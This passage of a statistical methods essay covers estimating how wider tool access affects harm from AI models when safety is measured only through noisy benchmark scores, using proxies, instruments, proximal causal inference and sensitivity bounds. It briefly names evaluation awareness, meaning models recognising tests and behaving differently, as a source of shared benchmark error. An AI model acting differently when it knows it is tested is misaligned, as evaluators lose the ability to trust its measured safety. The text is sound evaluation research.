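| 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle column, developers give more tools to safer models and ignore q. Among models with the same score, those with more tools are likely to be safer and to have had less coaching (a lower q). If q raises harm, as with the supplier to banks, the effect of a low q appears in the regression as a benefit of having more tools. If q lowers harm, the link between more tools and less coaching offsets some of the remaining confounding.

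The last column stays at 1 because differences in access among models with equal scores come only from w, which is unrelated to both q and safety. In potential-outcomes terms, q and safety are both unobserved confounders, and controlling for the score adjusts for both. This no longer works if w is related to q, for example because suppliers to banks also give their models more tools than the models' scores would justify.

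### Past harm as a Type II proxy

A Type I proxy restricts how people decide on access. The Type II proxy that de Luna and colleagues add to the older definition restricts what determines harm instead. Writing p for the proxy, the conditions are

x ⊥ (y0, p) | s, and likewise for y1

y0 ⊥ s | p, and likewise for y1

The first condition is that the proxy and the potential harms add no information about access once safety is known. This allows developers to use whatever they know privately about safety. The second is that safety adds no information about the potential harms once the proxy is known. An ordinary benchmark score can't meet the second condition unless it measures safety perfectly, because the safer of two models with the same score should do less harm. An earlier measurement of the outcome is more likely to meet it.

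De Luna and colleagues illustrate this with Wooldridge's study of job-training grants, which controlled for each firm's scrap rate in the previous year, 1987. He treated that rate as what they call a Type I proxy, meaning that firms with the same rate were equally likely to get a grant whatever their underlying productivity. This would be true if officials had looked only at scrap rates. De Luna and colleagues find a Type II reading more realistic, in which firms with the same 1987 rate would have had the same expected rate in 1988 without a grant, whatever their productivity.

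Both readings use the same regression, so its result can't show which is right. The case for Type II is that scrap rates persist, since a machine that ruined parts in 1987 probably still ruined them in 1988. In Wooldridge's regression, a firm whose scrap rate was 10% higher in 1987 had a rate about 8% higher in 1988. The grant and the earlier rate together explained 87% of the variation, while the grant alone explained almost none. This supports the Type II reading but doesn't prove it, because even a strong predictor can leave out some aspect of productivity that also influenced who got a grant.

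The equivalent for AI would be to compare models whose developers widened access with models that had the same harm in the previous month but whose developers did not widen access. Whether this removes the confounding depends on why harm varies from month to month. If a jailbreak spreads among users and keeps working, last month's harm carries over directly into this month's, as with the broken machine. But if each month's harm reflects a stable level of safety plus random monthly variation, past harm is only another noisy indicator of safety.

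In the running example, suppose last month's log harm was −2s plus luck with a variance of 1, and none of the luck carried over to this month. Safety would account for 4/5 of the variance in last month's log harm, giving it a reliability of 0.8. If developers acted on their own knowledge, the estimated effect of access would be 0.75, no better than with a benchmark of the same reliability. The large weekly swings in ChatGPT's production rates suggest that short records may contain a lot of luck. Averaging four months of harm would cut the variance of the luck to 0.25, raise the reliability to 0.94 and bring the estimate to 0.92, but a newly released model has no record to average.

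## Using several scores to correct the error

When developers act on their own knowledge of a model, controlling for a benchmark score or for a month of past harm removes only part of the bias. An analyst with two such measurements can sometimes remove the rest, because noise that affects only one of them does not add to the covariance between them.

### One score as an instrument for another

Wooldridge calls this the multiple-indicator solution. Suppose two benchmarks measure safety with error:

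z1 = s + e1

z2 = s + e2

Both scores meet redundancy and the indicator condition, and the two errors are unrelated to each other. Putting z1 − e1 in place of s in the harm equation gives

y = β1·x + γ·z1 + (u − γ·e1)

As with any indicator, the score z1 is correlated with the disturbance, here through e1. An instrument can correct this. It is a variable that is correlated with z1 but not with the disturbance. The second score qualifies because it is correlated with z1, since both depend on safety, and uncorrelated with u and e1.

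Two-stage least squares, the usual way to use an instrument, starts by regressing the first score on access and the second score. If both scores have a reliability of 0.8, the running example gives

predicted z1 = 0.125·x + 0.75·z2

The second stage regresses harm on access and this predicted score. We can derive its coefficients from a plain regression of harm on access and z2, which gives 0.75 and −1.5. Since z2 has a weight of 0.75 in the predicted score, the coefficient on the predicted score is −1.5/0.75 = −2. Access has a weight of 0.125 in the predicted score, which contributes −2 × 0.125 = −0.25 to the plain regression's coefficient on access. Removing that contribution leaves 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the true effect.

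The predicted score is also the best straight-line prediction of safety from access and z2, so the part of safety it misses is unrelated to access. The predicted score therefore meets the proxy condition, although neither original score does.

The scores can be in different units. If the first score rises by δ1 points per unit of safety, its coefficient becomes γ/δ1 and the coefficient on access stays the same. The analyst also doesn't need to know which regressors are related to safety. Wooldridge contrasts this method with leaving safety in the disturbance and finding an instrument for access itself. That instrument, such as the date of a rival's launch, would have to be unrelated to safety.

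Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but it would only halve the error variance. The estimate would be 0.86, and entering both scores as controls would give the same result.

In real data, the answer depends somewhat on which score is used as the instrument, as it did with Wooldridge's two tests of ability. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv developed a method that uses each measurement as an instrument for the other and combines the results (*Experimenting with Measurement Error*, 2019). They re-ran three classic experiments and found that correcting for measurement error changed the results substantially.

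The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 models and a variance of 4 in the other causes of harm, the standard error is about 0.24 with one score as a control and 0.27 with the second as an instrument. If both scores had a reliability of only 0.25, the latter would be about 0.65, too large to tell whether access does any harm. The instrument would also be weak, meaning that it adds little to predicting the first score once access is known. The first-stage F statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, would be about 4, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Weak instruments can cause large biases even in huge samples. Wooldridge's example is a study of schooling that used quarter of birth as an instrument and had over 300,000 observations. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, note that instrumental-variable estimates are also biased in finite samples,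 and argue that it is sometimes acceptable to ignore measurement error in a control.

### Errors that the scores share

The method depends on the errors being unrelated. Let their covariance be c. Once access is held fixed, the scores vary only through v, the part of safety that access does not predict, and through their errors. The coefficient on the first score is now the covariance of harm with z2 divided by the covariance of z1 with z2, both at fixed access:

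γ·Var(v) / (Var(v) + c)

Since Var(v) = 1 − ρ², the share of the original bias that survives is

c / (1 − ρ² + c)

This is the formula for a single noisy score, with c in place of the whole error variance. The instrument removes the effect of the error unique to each score but not of the error the scores share. In the running example, where reliability is 0.8, each error has a variance of 0.25.

| Covariance of the errors (c) | Correlation of the errors | Estimate with second score as instrument | Estimate with both scores as controls |
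|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.4 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the last row the scores are identical, so the second adds no information. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't remove the error they share. If every pair of scores has an error covariance of c, the error variance of their average shrinks towards c as their number grows. Averaging a hundred such benchmarks would therefore leave about as much bias as using one as the score and another as its instrument.

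The correlation of 0.28 in the third row was measured, though not in safety research. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two ways of scoring how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28 because both contained that run's noise. Li and Ni avoid this shared noise by taking the two scores from different runs. For two noisier scores, each with a reliability of 0.5, the same correlation would leave 27% of the bias, still much less than the 57% left by one such score.

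Prompt format is another source of shared error. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that the small model Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Llama's drop disappeared when the same examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat. If testers put the examples in the prompt itself for two benchmarks, both scores would understate Llama's ability, and a regression would treat their agreement as evidence about the model. Benchmarks with similar questions can also share error. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits a statistical model to leaderboard scores and finds signs that two ability benchmarks, ARC and WinoGrande, share something beyond the general factor.

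Benchmarks also share error if the same language model grades them, and perhaps even if the graders are only related models. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had language models rate how much AI could help with work tasks, and used one model's ratings as an instrument for another's. On 114 tasks, the ratings from two Claude models had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.41 and 0.31 with those from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. That would be right if the Claude models agreed because they were accurate, but they may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

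The correlations give some support to the second explanation. If all three models made independent errors, the reliability of the first Claude model would be 0.77 × 0.41/0.31 = 1.02, just above the maximum of 1, though with 114 tasks this could easily be chance. If all three models were instead equally reliable, their reliability would be about 0.36, the average correlation between families. Using one Claude model as an instrument for the other would then leave about 60% of the bias in the running example, compared with 70% for one model's ratings alone. The study reports a first-stage F statistic of 111,917, which rules out a weak instrument but doesn't show that the errors are independent, because shared error would make that statistic larger.

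Evaluation awareness could affect any test that a model recognises as a test. The near-perfect agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings would show that both tests were almost free of noise if their errors were independent, but a shared error could also produce that agreement.

If the shared error also depends on access, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose each extra unit of access raises both scores by 0.5 without making models safer. With one score as a control, the estimate was 1.5. With the second as an instrument it is 2, because the method removes the random noise and then gives full weight to the shifted score. Only the shift in the score that enters the regression causes this bias. A shift in the instrument does not bias the estimate if it is proportional to access, because the first stage already includes access.

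A test score and data from real use probably share less error than two test scores do. In real use, users rather than benchmark designers write the requests, and the requests contain fewer signs of a test. The two measures can still share error if the same language model grades both, as in OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with production rates. Incident reports don't need an automated grader, but they have their own errors, such as extra reports about famous models.

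Production data have a different weakness as an instrument. If some of last month's luck persists, last month's record is correlated with the disturbance. That correlation makes the record invalid as an instrument, but it does no harm if the record is instead used as the measurement that enters the regression.

### Proximal causal inference

Proximal causal inference is a more general method that gives the two measurements different roles. Miao and colleagues proved the main result, and Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, built a wider framework on it. One measurement is a treatment-side proxy, which may influence who gets the treatment. The other is an outcome-side proxy, which may influence the outcome or share causes with it. Write z for the first and p for the second. Besides requiring that safety accounts for all the confounding,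 the method needs two conditions:

y ⊥ z | x, s

p ⊥ (x, z) | s

The first is redundancy for z. The second means that once safety is known, the outcome-side proxy gives no further information about access or the other proxy, which rules out shared error.

Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, give an example from research on COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccinated people may have differed from others in how readily they sought medical care. The treatment-side proxy was whether a person had visited a clinic for other immunisations before the COVID-19 vaccine existed. The outcome-side proxy was whether doctors later diagnosed the person with conditions the vaccine should not affect, such as injuries or eye and ear disorders. If vaccinated people had fewer injuries, something other than the vaccine was probably responsible, and the size of that difference helps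 to correct the main comparison.

For AI systems, a published benchmark score could be the treatment-side proxy and harm before the change in access could be the outcome-side one.

| Measurement | Suitable role | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Published score that companies consult before granting tools | treatment side | staff monitor high scorers less closely |
| Harm during a trial in which every model had the same tools | outcome side | companies set access partly in response to lucky or unlucky months |
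| Private test that nobody used in deciding on access | either | it shares a grader or prompts with the other measurement |

Under linear relations, the analyst runs two regressions, harm on x and z, and then p on x and z. If the coefficients are Ax and Az in the first and Bx and Bz in the second, the formula that Miao and colleagues give for the effect of access is

β1 = Ax − Az·Bx/Bz

The second regression shows how much of the apparent effect of access comes from differences in safety, and the formula subtracts that amount. A least-squares regression that includes p and uses z as its instrument gives the same answer, so the multiple-indicator method is a special case of instrumental-variables estimation.

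To see why the roles matter, take the earlier case in which developers give equal weight to the published score and to their own knowledge of safety. Both measurements have a reliability of 0.8. Let p be last month's log harm, rescaled to the units of safety and reversed so that higher means safer, and suppose half of last month's luck carries over to this month. The regressions then give Ax = 0.866, Az = −1.540, Bx = 0.067 and Bz = 0.770, and

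β1 = 0.866 + 1.540 × 0.067/0.770 = 1

| How the analyst uses the measurements | Estimated effect of access (truth: 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Published score as a control | 0.87 |
| Past harm as a control | 0.88 |
| Both as controls | 0.96 |
| Past harm in the regression, published score as instrument | 1 |
| Published score in the regression, past harm as instrument | 1.37 |

Swapping the two measurements' roles is worse than entering both as ordinary controls. The published score can't take the outcome-side role because its errors influenced access, and past harm can't take the treatment-side role because the chance factors that affected it also affect later harm. An analyst who is unsure which role each measurement should take might do better entering both as ordinary controls. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) adds that the two proxies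 are valid or invalid only as a pair, so changing one can make the other invalid.

### Bridge functions and completeness

The general version does not need straight lines. It uses a bridge function h(p, x), which turns the outcome-side proxy into a stand-in for harm. Among models with the same safety and access, the average of the bridge function must equal average harm:

E(y | x, s) = E(h(p, x) | x, s)

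In the linear example, h = x − 2p works. Past harm p is a noisy version of s, but its noise averages out among equally safe models, so h averages x − 2s. An analyst can't check this equation directly, because s is unobserved. But the two conditions on the proxies imply that the same function satisfies an equation with z in place of s:

E(y | x, z) = E(h(p, x) | x, z)

Everything here is observable, so the analyst can look for a function that fits. To estimate average harm at a given level of access, they set x to that level and average h over all the models. Neither step requires estimating any model's safety.

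Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that a small amount of uncertainty in the data can produce a very large amount in the solution to this equation. Analysts usually prevent this by assuming a simple form for h, such as a straight line, but doing so brings back some of the assumptions the general method was meant to avoid.

The proxies must also be rich enough to reflect all the relevant differences in safety, a requirement called completeness. In its simplest form, where safety and both proxies come in categories, each proxy needs at least as many categories as safety has. Suppose models are unsafe, middling or safe, and cause on average 10, 9 and 2 incidents. The outcome-side proxy is a pass/fail test that they pass 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A bridge function can then take only two values at a given level of access, one for a pass and one for a fail. Setting these to 1 and 11 matches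 the unsafe and safe models exactly:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

But for middling models it gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6, when the right number is 9. A test with three grades would allow a third value. The treatment-side proxy would then also need three categories, since each category supplies one equation for finding those values.

A benchmark with 400 items has many possible scores, so too few categories is rarely the problem, and too few dimensions is more likely to be. If safety has three separate parts, as the factor analysis of eight benchmarks suggested, a linear analysis needs at least three measurements in each role, and together they must reflect all three parts. Two refusal scores with independent errors do only as well as one perfect refusal score, which would give an estimate of 0.34 in the earlier example with two nearly unrelated parts of safety.

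Completeness involves the unobserved variable, so nobody can test it directly. Cui and colleagues point to mathematical results suggesting that it usually holds when the proxies are continuous and outnumber the dimensions of the confounder. When the proxies have too few categories for completeness to hold, it may still be possible to test whether access has any effect on harm. Miao and colleagues do this by checking whether differences in the outcome-side proxy can explain all the differences in harm. If safety has three levels, the outcome-side proxy has three grades and access has two levels, a pass/fail treatment-side proxy is enough, because access and that proxy together divide the models into four groups, one more than the number of safety levels.

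### What happens when the proxies are invalid

*Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) derives the bias in linear models when an extra hidden factor affects both proxies, which is a more general form of the shared-error problem. If the extra factor and the real confounder shift the proxies' association in the same direction, and the confounder has the same effect on the outcome with or without the treatment, the proximal estimate is always less biased than an unadjusted one. If they shift it in opposite directions, the proximal estimate can be arbitrarily more biased.

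The formula for two scores shows why. The surviving share of the bias lies between 0 and 1 when c is positive, but the denominator 1 − ρ² + c can approach zero when c is negative. For two scores with a reliability of 0.5 and an error covariance of −0.6, the estimated effect of access in the running example would be 5. Safety benchmarks could plausibly have negatively related errors. For example, a general tendency to refuse requests raises scores on HarmBench and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard. If that tendency has no effect on the harm in question, it adds errors of opposite sign to the two scores. Cobzaru and colleagues tentatively recommend choosing positively associated proxies. They also find cases in which entering both proxies as ordinary controls leaves less bias than the proximal method.

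An analyst who doubts completeness can settle for a range of possible effects. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives such bounds, and a single proxy can be enough. Suppose 60% of models with a browser pass a test, compared with 40% of those without one, and the two groups cause on average 12 and 6 incidents. Dividing the first group's share by the second's gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for a pass and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for a fail. Multiplying each ratio by 6 gives a range of 4 to 9 incidents that the first group would have caused on average without browsers. Subtracting that range from 12 shows that browsers added between 3 and 8.

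These bounds don't require completeness, but they do require that the test result is unrelated to having a browser among equally safe models, and that some bridge function exists with no negative values. The second requirement excludes very noisy tests. If a test were pure noise, both groups would have equal pass rates, and the range would shrink to the single number 6, the harm of the models without browsers, which would look precise even though the test was useless. Ghassami and colleagues also give bounds for two proxies that both violate the usual conditions, for example because access affects the outcome-side proxy. The proxies must still be independent of each other once access and all the confounders are known, so this method doesn't solve the problem of shared error.

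Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies*, allow some treatment-side proxies to be invalid, even if the analyst doesn't know which. An analyst with five published scores might assume that at least two are valid. The other three could be invalid because, say, customers relax their monitoring when those scores are high. The valid scores don't have to be a majority. But the method needs a stronger form of completeness, and the fewer valid proxies the analyst assumes, the stronger it has to be. Yu and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with different assumed minimums, since the estimate should stay about the same as long as the minimum is not too high.

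The outcome-side proxies must still be valid. Yu and colleagues think these are often easier to find, because a treatment can't affect an outcome measured before the treatment began. For AI models, this is a reason to use harm records from before a change in access.

### The lack of applications to AI safety

No published study seems to have applied either the multiple-indicator method or proximal causal inference to AI safety scores. Espinal Maya uses a similar technique, but to measure occupations with language models rather than to measure the models' safety. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) argues that many central decisions about language models are causal questions, and predicts that answering them will need new methods.

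A lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle than theory. An outside analyst can get several benchmark scores for dozens of models, but those scores are the measurements most likely to share error. Production rates would make a better second measurement, but developers keep them private, and OpenAI's own comparison with public chats covered only five models. A regression with access and one score estimates three coefficients, including the constant, so five models would leave two degrees of freedom. Pooling records from several companies would help if they measured misbehaviour the same way and recorded how much access each model had.

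## Testing the conditions and bounding the remaining bias

An analyst with one benchmark score and no production data can test some of the conditions, but not the proxy condition. Handling that condition requires either a better measure of safety for some of the models or a calculation of how much bias could remain.

### What ordinary data can test

Relevance is the easiest condition to test where harm data exist, because the coefficient on the score shows whether the score helps predict harm among models with equal access. A clear relation does not prove that the score tracks safety, since checking high-scoring models less often could also produce one. But a useless score would usually fail the test.

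When the proxy condition fails, the coefficient on access is β1 + γπ, where π is the slope on access when access and the score together predict safety. In the running example with λ = 0.8, this coefficient is 0.75. The true effect, β1, could be 0.75 with π = 0, 1 with γπ = −0.25, or 2 with γπ = −1.25. All three produce the same relations between access, score and harm, so more data on those variables cannot distinguish them. Redundancy is also hard to test, because testing it requires comparing models with equal latent safety, which is unmeasured.

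Evaluators can check that a scoring tool responds to the model and not just to noise. *When No Benchmark Exists* does this with a Norwegian test. With the stronger graders and questioners, a run of an intact model outscored a run of a copy with its refusals disabled at least 89% of the time. The model under test also affected scores more than the models that questioned and graded it. For intact models, a single run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 from the ten-run average. An average of nine runs was typically 0.9 points from it, but that figure overstates how stable the scores are, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving one run out moves the average by only a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3/9 is 0.9. The average of a fresh set of ten runs would typically be almost 3 points from the long-run average. A score can pass all of these checks and still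 fail the proxy condition, because none of them involves how companies decide on access.

With two scores, the indicator condition becomes partly testable. Bollinger and Minier point out that two ratios then estimate the same quantity, which is how strongly one score responds to safety relative to the other:

Cov(z2, y)/Cov(z1, y) and Cov(z2, x)/Cov(z1, x)

For two scores in the same units, both ratios should be 1. If each unit of access inflated only the second score by 0.5, the ratio with access would be 2 in the running example, while the ratio with harm would stay at 1. The check would miss inflation that affected both scores equally. A mismatch would also appear if companies had set access by looking at one of the scores, but this would not be a problem because it would make that score a proxy.

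### Validation samples

For a validation sample of the models, the analyst obtains a better measure of safety, such as a production rate or the result of several weeks of expert testing. The analyst then regresses that measure on access and the score to estimate π, which should be zero if the proxy condition holds.

If it isn't zero, the analyst can use it to correct the main estimate. The arithmetic is the same as when a second score is used as an instrument, but only some of the models need the second measurement. In the running example with λ = 0.8, π is 0.125, and the correction moves the estimate from 0.75 to 1.

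The better measure can be noisy, because it is the outcome variable in its regression. But its errors must be unrelated to access and to the score, so it should not use the benchmark's grader. The relation between safety, access and score must also be the same in the validation sample as in the full data. Analysts may choose models for the validation sample by their access and scores, and pairs with similar scores but very different access are especially informative. Choosing models because they had caused incidents would bias the result.

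The sample has to be fairly large. With 20 models and a perfect measure of safety, the standard error of π would be about 0.11, so a true value of 0.125 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Halving the standard error would take about 80 models.

The closest existing example is Carroll's calibration of difficult prompts against the production rates of earlier GPT-5 models. It can show how a test score relates to behaviour in use, but it can't estimate π, because all the models ran in the same product and presumably had similar tools. A validation sample for tool access would need models with different tool access.

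### Whether the coefficient moves

A much more common check is to add the score and see whether the coefficient on access changes. The size of the movement is

(coefficient on the score) × (slope of the score on access)

Noise in the score shrinks the first factor but not the second, so a coefficient may barely move just because the score is a poor proxy.

Pei and colleagues therefore prefer to test the second factor alone, by regressing the control on the regressor. They compared this with a formal test of whether the coefficient moved, calculating how often each would detect confounding in samples of 100 when noise made up 85% of the variation in the control at a given value of the regressor. Across the strengths of confounding they considered, the movement test would detect it at most about 65% of the time, while the regression test would detect the strongest confounding almost every time.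 In their simulations, the movement test did worse than calculated against weak and moderate confounding, but better against strong confounding. In the running example with 100 models, λ = 0.25 and a variance of 4 in the other causes of harm, the slope of the score on access would be significant about 73% of the time and the movement in the coefficient about 50%.

Most researchers also judge the movement by eye, which is unreliable because the two estimates come from the same data and their errors are highly correlated. The difference between them can therefore be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. In the simulations, however, the movement test was the more powerful test when researchers added four accurately measured controls that were all related to the regressor.

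Spanos (2006), in *Revisiting the omitted variables argument*, objects to comparing estimates without their standard errors. In his example, the coefficient is 0.796 before adding the controls and 0.802 after. The effect looks robust if the standard error stays near 0.01, but if it rises from 0.012 to 1.2, the second estimate is compatible with no effect. Spanos thinks this second case suggests a spurious relationship, but an estimate that imprecise is just as compatible with a large effect. Controlling for a safety score could similarly inflate the standard error if companies set access almost entirely by that score, since few models with equal scores would then differ in access.

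Regressing the score on access tests only whether the estimate that omits the score is confounded. If companies use nothing but the score to decide on access, the slope will be large, but controlling for the score will remove all the confounding. The slope can also be nonzero because tools inflate scores. A slope of zero is reassuring only about the traits the score measures. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) makes the same point about balance tests in general.

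### Adding more scores

Researchers also try several proxies in turn and report the range of estimates. Bollinger and Minier show that this range can be misleading. In one set of their simulations, the true effect was 1 and the regressor had a correlation of 0.5 with the unobserved variable. The estimate averaged 1.29 with the worst choice of proxies and 1.05 with all three proxies. Every choice of proxies biased the estimate upward, so the range contained the true value in only 9% of samples.

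Still, if every score is an indicator, the true effect lies beyond the estimate that uses all of them, in the direction the estimate moved from its value with no score. In the running example with λ = 0.8 and independent errors, the estimate would be 0 with no score, 0.75 with one, 0.86 with two and 0.90 with three.

But the estimates can also level off before they reach the true value. If every pair of scores had an error covariance of 0.15, the sequence would be 0.75, 0.79 and 0.80, and it would never rise above 0.83. An analyst could mistake this leveling off for convergence on the true value.

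Bollinger and Minier use a reverse regression to find a limit on the other side. The analyst regresses the score on harm and access, then rearranges the equation to put harm on the left. This assumes that access and safety are the only causes of harm, so any harm that the score and access don't predict must come from error in the score. In the running example, with a variance of 4 in the other causes of harm, the limit is 2.33. If the score is an indicator, the true effect must then lie between 0.75 and 2.33, even if the analyst knows nothing about the score's reliability. In the simulations, such bounds averaged 0.34 to 1.05 and contained the true value in 92% of samples. They can be very wide, and averaged −3.72 to 1.26 when the correlation with the unobserved variable was 0.9.

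### Correcting for an assumed reliability

An analyst who has some idea of the score's reliability can narrow this range. The share of the bias that survives depends on the true correlation between access and safety, which nobody observes. But the observed correlation r between access and the score satisfies r² = λρ², so the surviving share is

k = (1 − λ)/(1 − r²)

The estimate without the score is β1 plus the full bias, and the estimate with it is β1 plus k times the bias. Eliminating the bias from these two equations gives

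β1 = (adjusted − k·unadjusted)/(1 − k)

In the running example, the unadjusted estimate is 0, the adjusted estimate is 0.75 and r² is 0.2. If λ = 0.8, then k = 0.25 and the corrected estimate is 0.75/0.75 = 1. If λ = 0.5, then k = 0.625 and the corrected estimate is 0.75/0.375 = 2.

The correction needs another term when the error is differential. If each unit of access inflates the score by δ, the corrected estimate changes by c·δ/(1 − k), where c is the coefficient on the score (−1.5 here). In this version, 1 − λ is the share of random noise in the observed scores.

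| λ | k | δ = −0.1 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Every entry is consistent with the same three observed numbers. On the invented 400-item benchmark, δ = 0.1 is only half a percentage point per unit of access, but it changes the estimate by 0.2 when λ = 0.8 and by 0.4 when λ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, every row would give zero, because inflation would account for the whole relation between score and access.

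The correction becomes unstable as λ approaches r². At λ = 0.25, about the value Gringras estimated for a composite of four benchmarks, the corrected estimate with δ = 0 would be 12. The harm data rule out an estimate this large. The reverse-regression limit of 2.33 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.46, and a lower reliability would imply that safety explained more than all of the variation in harm.

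Developers often estimate reliability by rerunning a test or comparing its two halves. Both methods miss errors that repeat every time, such as a grader's consistent leniency toward one model, so the result is better treated as an upper limit on λ. To estimate δ, testers could run the same model with and without its tools. That would measure the tools' direct effect on the score, but not differences between companies in how they prepare for tests. The earlier audit of HarmBench could not rule out such differences either.

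### Sensitivity to any omitted cause

Cinelli and Hazlett's method does not assume that the score is an indicator. It asks how strongly an omitted cause would have to be related to access and to harm to change the conclusion. Their robustness value applies to an omitted cause that explains equal shares of the remaining variation in both, and gives the share at which the estimate would fall to zero. It requires only the t-statistic and the degrees of freedom. With f = |t|/√df,

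RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With 100 models, the estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.24, so t is about 3.1, f is 0.31 and the robustness value is 0.27. An omitted cause that explained less than 27% of the remaining variation in both access and harm could not reduce the estimate to zero.

In the running example, the safety that the score misses explains about 6% of the remaining variation in access and 16% in harm. With these values, Cinelli and Hazlett's formula gives a bias of magnitude 0.25, which matches the known error. The formula does not give the direction of the bias. In this example, the bias makes access look less harmful than it is.

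Judging which shares are plausible is hard. Cinelli and Hazlett let analysts set limits by comparing the omitted variable with an observed one. Their example is a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more supportive of peace. Attackers had singled out women, so the researchers could argue that no omitted cause was as closely related to injury as gender was. An analyst of AI systems could perhaps argue that the part of safety that the score misses is less closely related to access than a model's price is.

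The score would be a risky benchmark for this comparison. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier sensitivity methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls are correlated with the omitted variable. A safety score is meant to correlate with latent safety, so the analyst should reason about the part of safety that the score misses.

### Few models and fewer developers

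These calculations treat the observed correlations as known, but most studies have too few models to estimate them well. Sheahan and Carroll found an average correlation of 0.57 between rankings by replay score and by production rate. A single correlation of that size across five models would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.97. With 81 models, as in HELM Safety, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.70, which is still wide for a control variable. If the correlation between an indicator and latent safety lay in that range, between 58% and 87% of the bias would remain in the running example.

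*IatroBench* (2026), which tests what language models leave out of clinical answers, predicted that models with more intensive safety training would show a larger gap on one of its measures. Its five models were too few to show whether this relation exists. The rank correlation was 0.10, with a 90% interval of −0.79 to 0.85, and it would have needed to exceed 0.90 to be significant.

Small samples can also produce strong correlations by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two agent benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of the seven-model sets drawn at random from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

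Models from the same developer are not independent either, because they share training data and methods. The 18 models came from eight developers, and leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39. If 81 models came equally from nine developers, and half of the variance in each variable was between developers, a rough adjustment would divide the number of models by 1 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3, leaving the equivalent of 27 independent models. The interval for a correlation of 0.57 would then be about 0.24 to 0.78.

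*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accounts for correlation among models in the same family by giving each family its own baseline and its own relation between size and accuracy. The paper notes that the confidence intervals would be too narrow without these terms. Standard errors that allow for correlation within groups are another option, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that they need about 50 groups, and few comparisons of AI models include that many developers. With 11 to 20 groups, according to the same paper, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

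### Limits for rare harms

For rare harms, the number of test prompts matters as well as the number of models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time.

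| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Benchmarks can still be useful on Kaur's account. For example, 520 clean answers are strong evidence that a model's failure rate is below about 1%. Comparing two models is harder, because detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

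A score used as a control variable needs to measure differences in failure rates between models. Suppose failure rates average 1 in 1,000 across models, with a standard deviation of half that. A score based on 520 prompts would have a reliability of about 0.12, and adjusting for it would leave 91% of the bias in the running example. With 10,000 prompts, the reliability would be 0.71 and 35% of the bias would remain.

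These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Benchmark designers often write many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others the same way. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The limits also apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result therefore sets no limit on failures in deployment unless something else links test results to deployment.

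Adaptive testing, in which an expert adjusts each attempt based on the last, may help. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an adaptive campaign finds the harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that found nothing would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and testers can learn its detection rate only by trying it on a model they know is unsafe.

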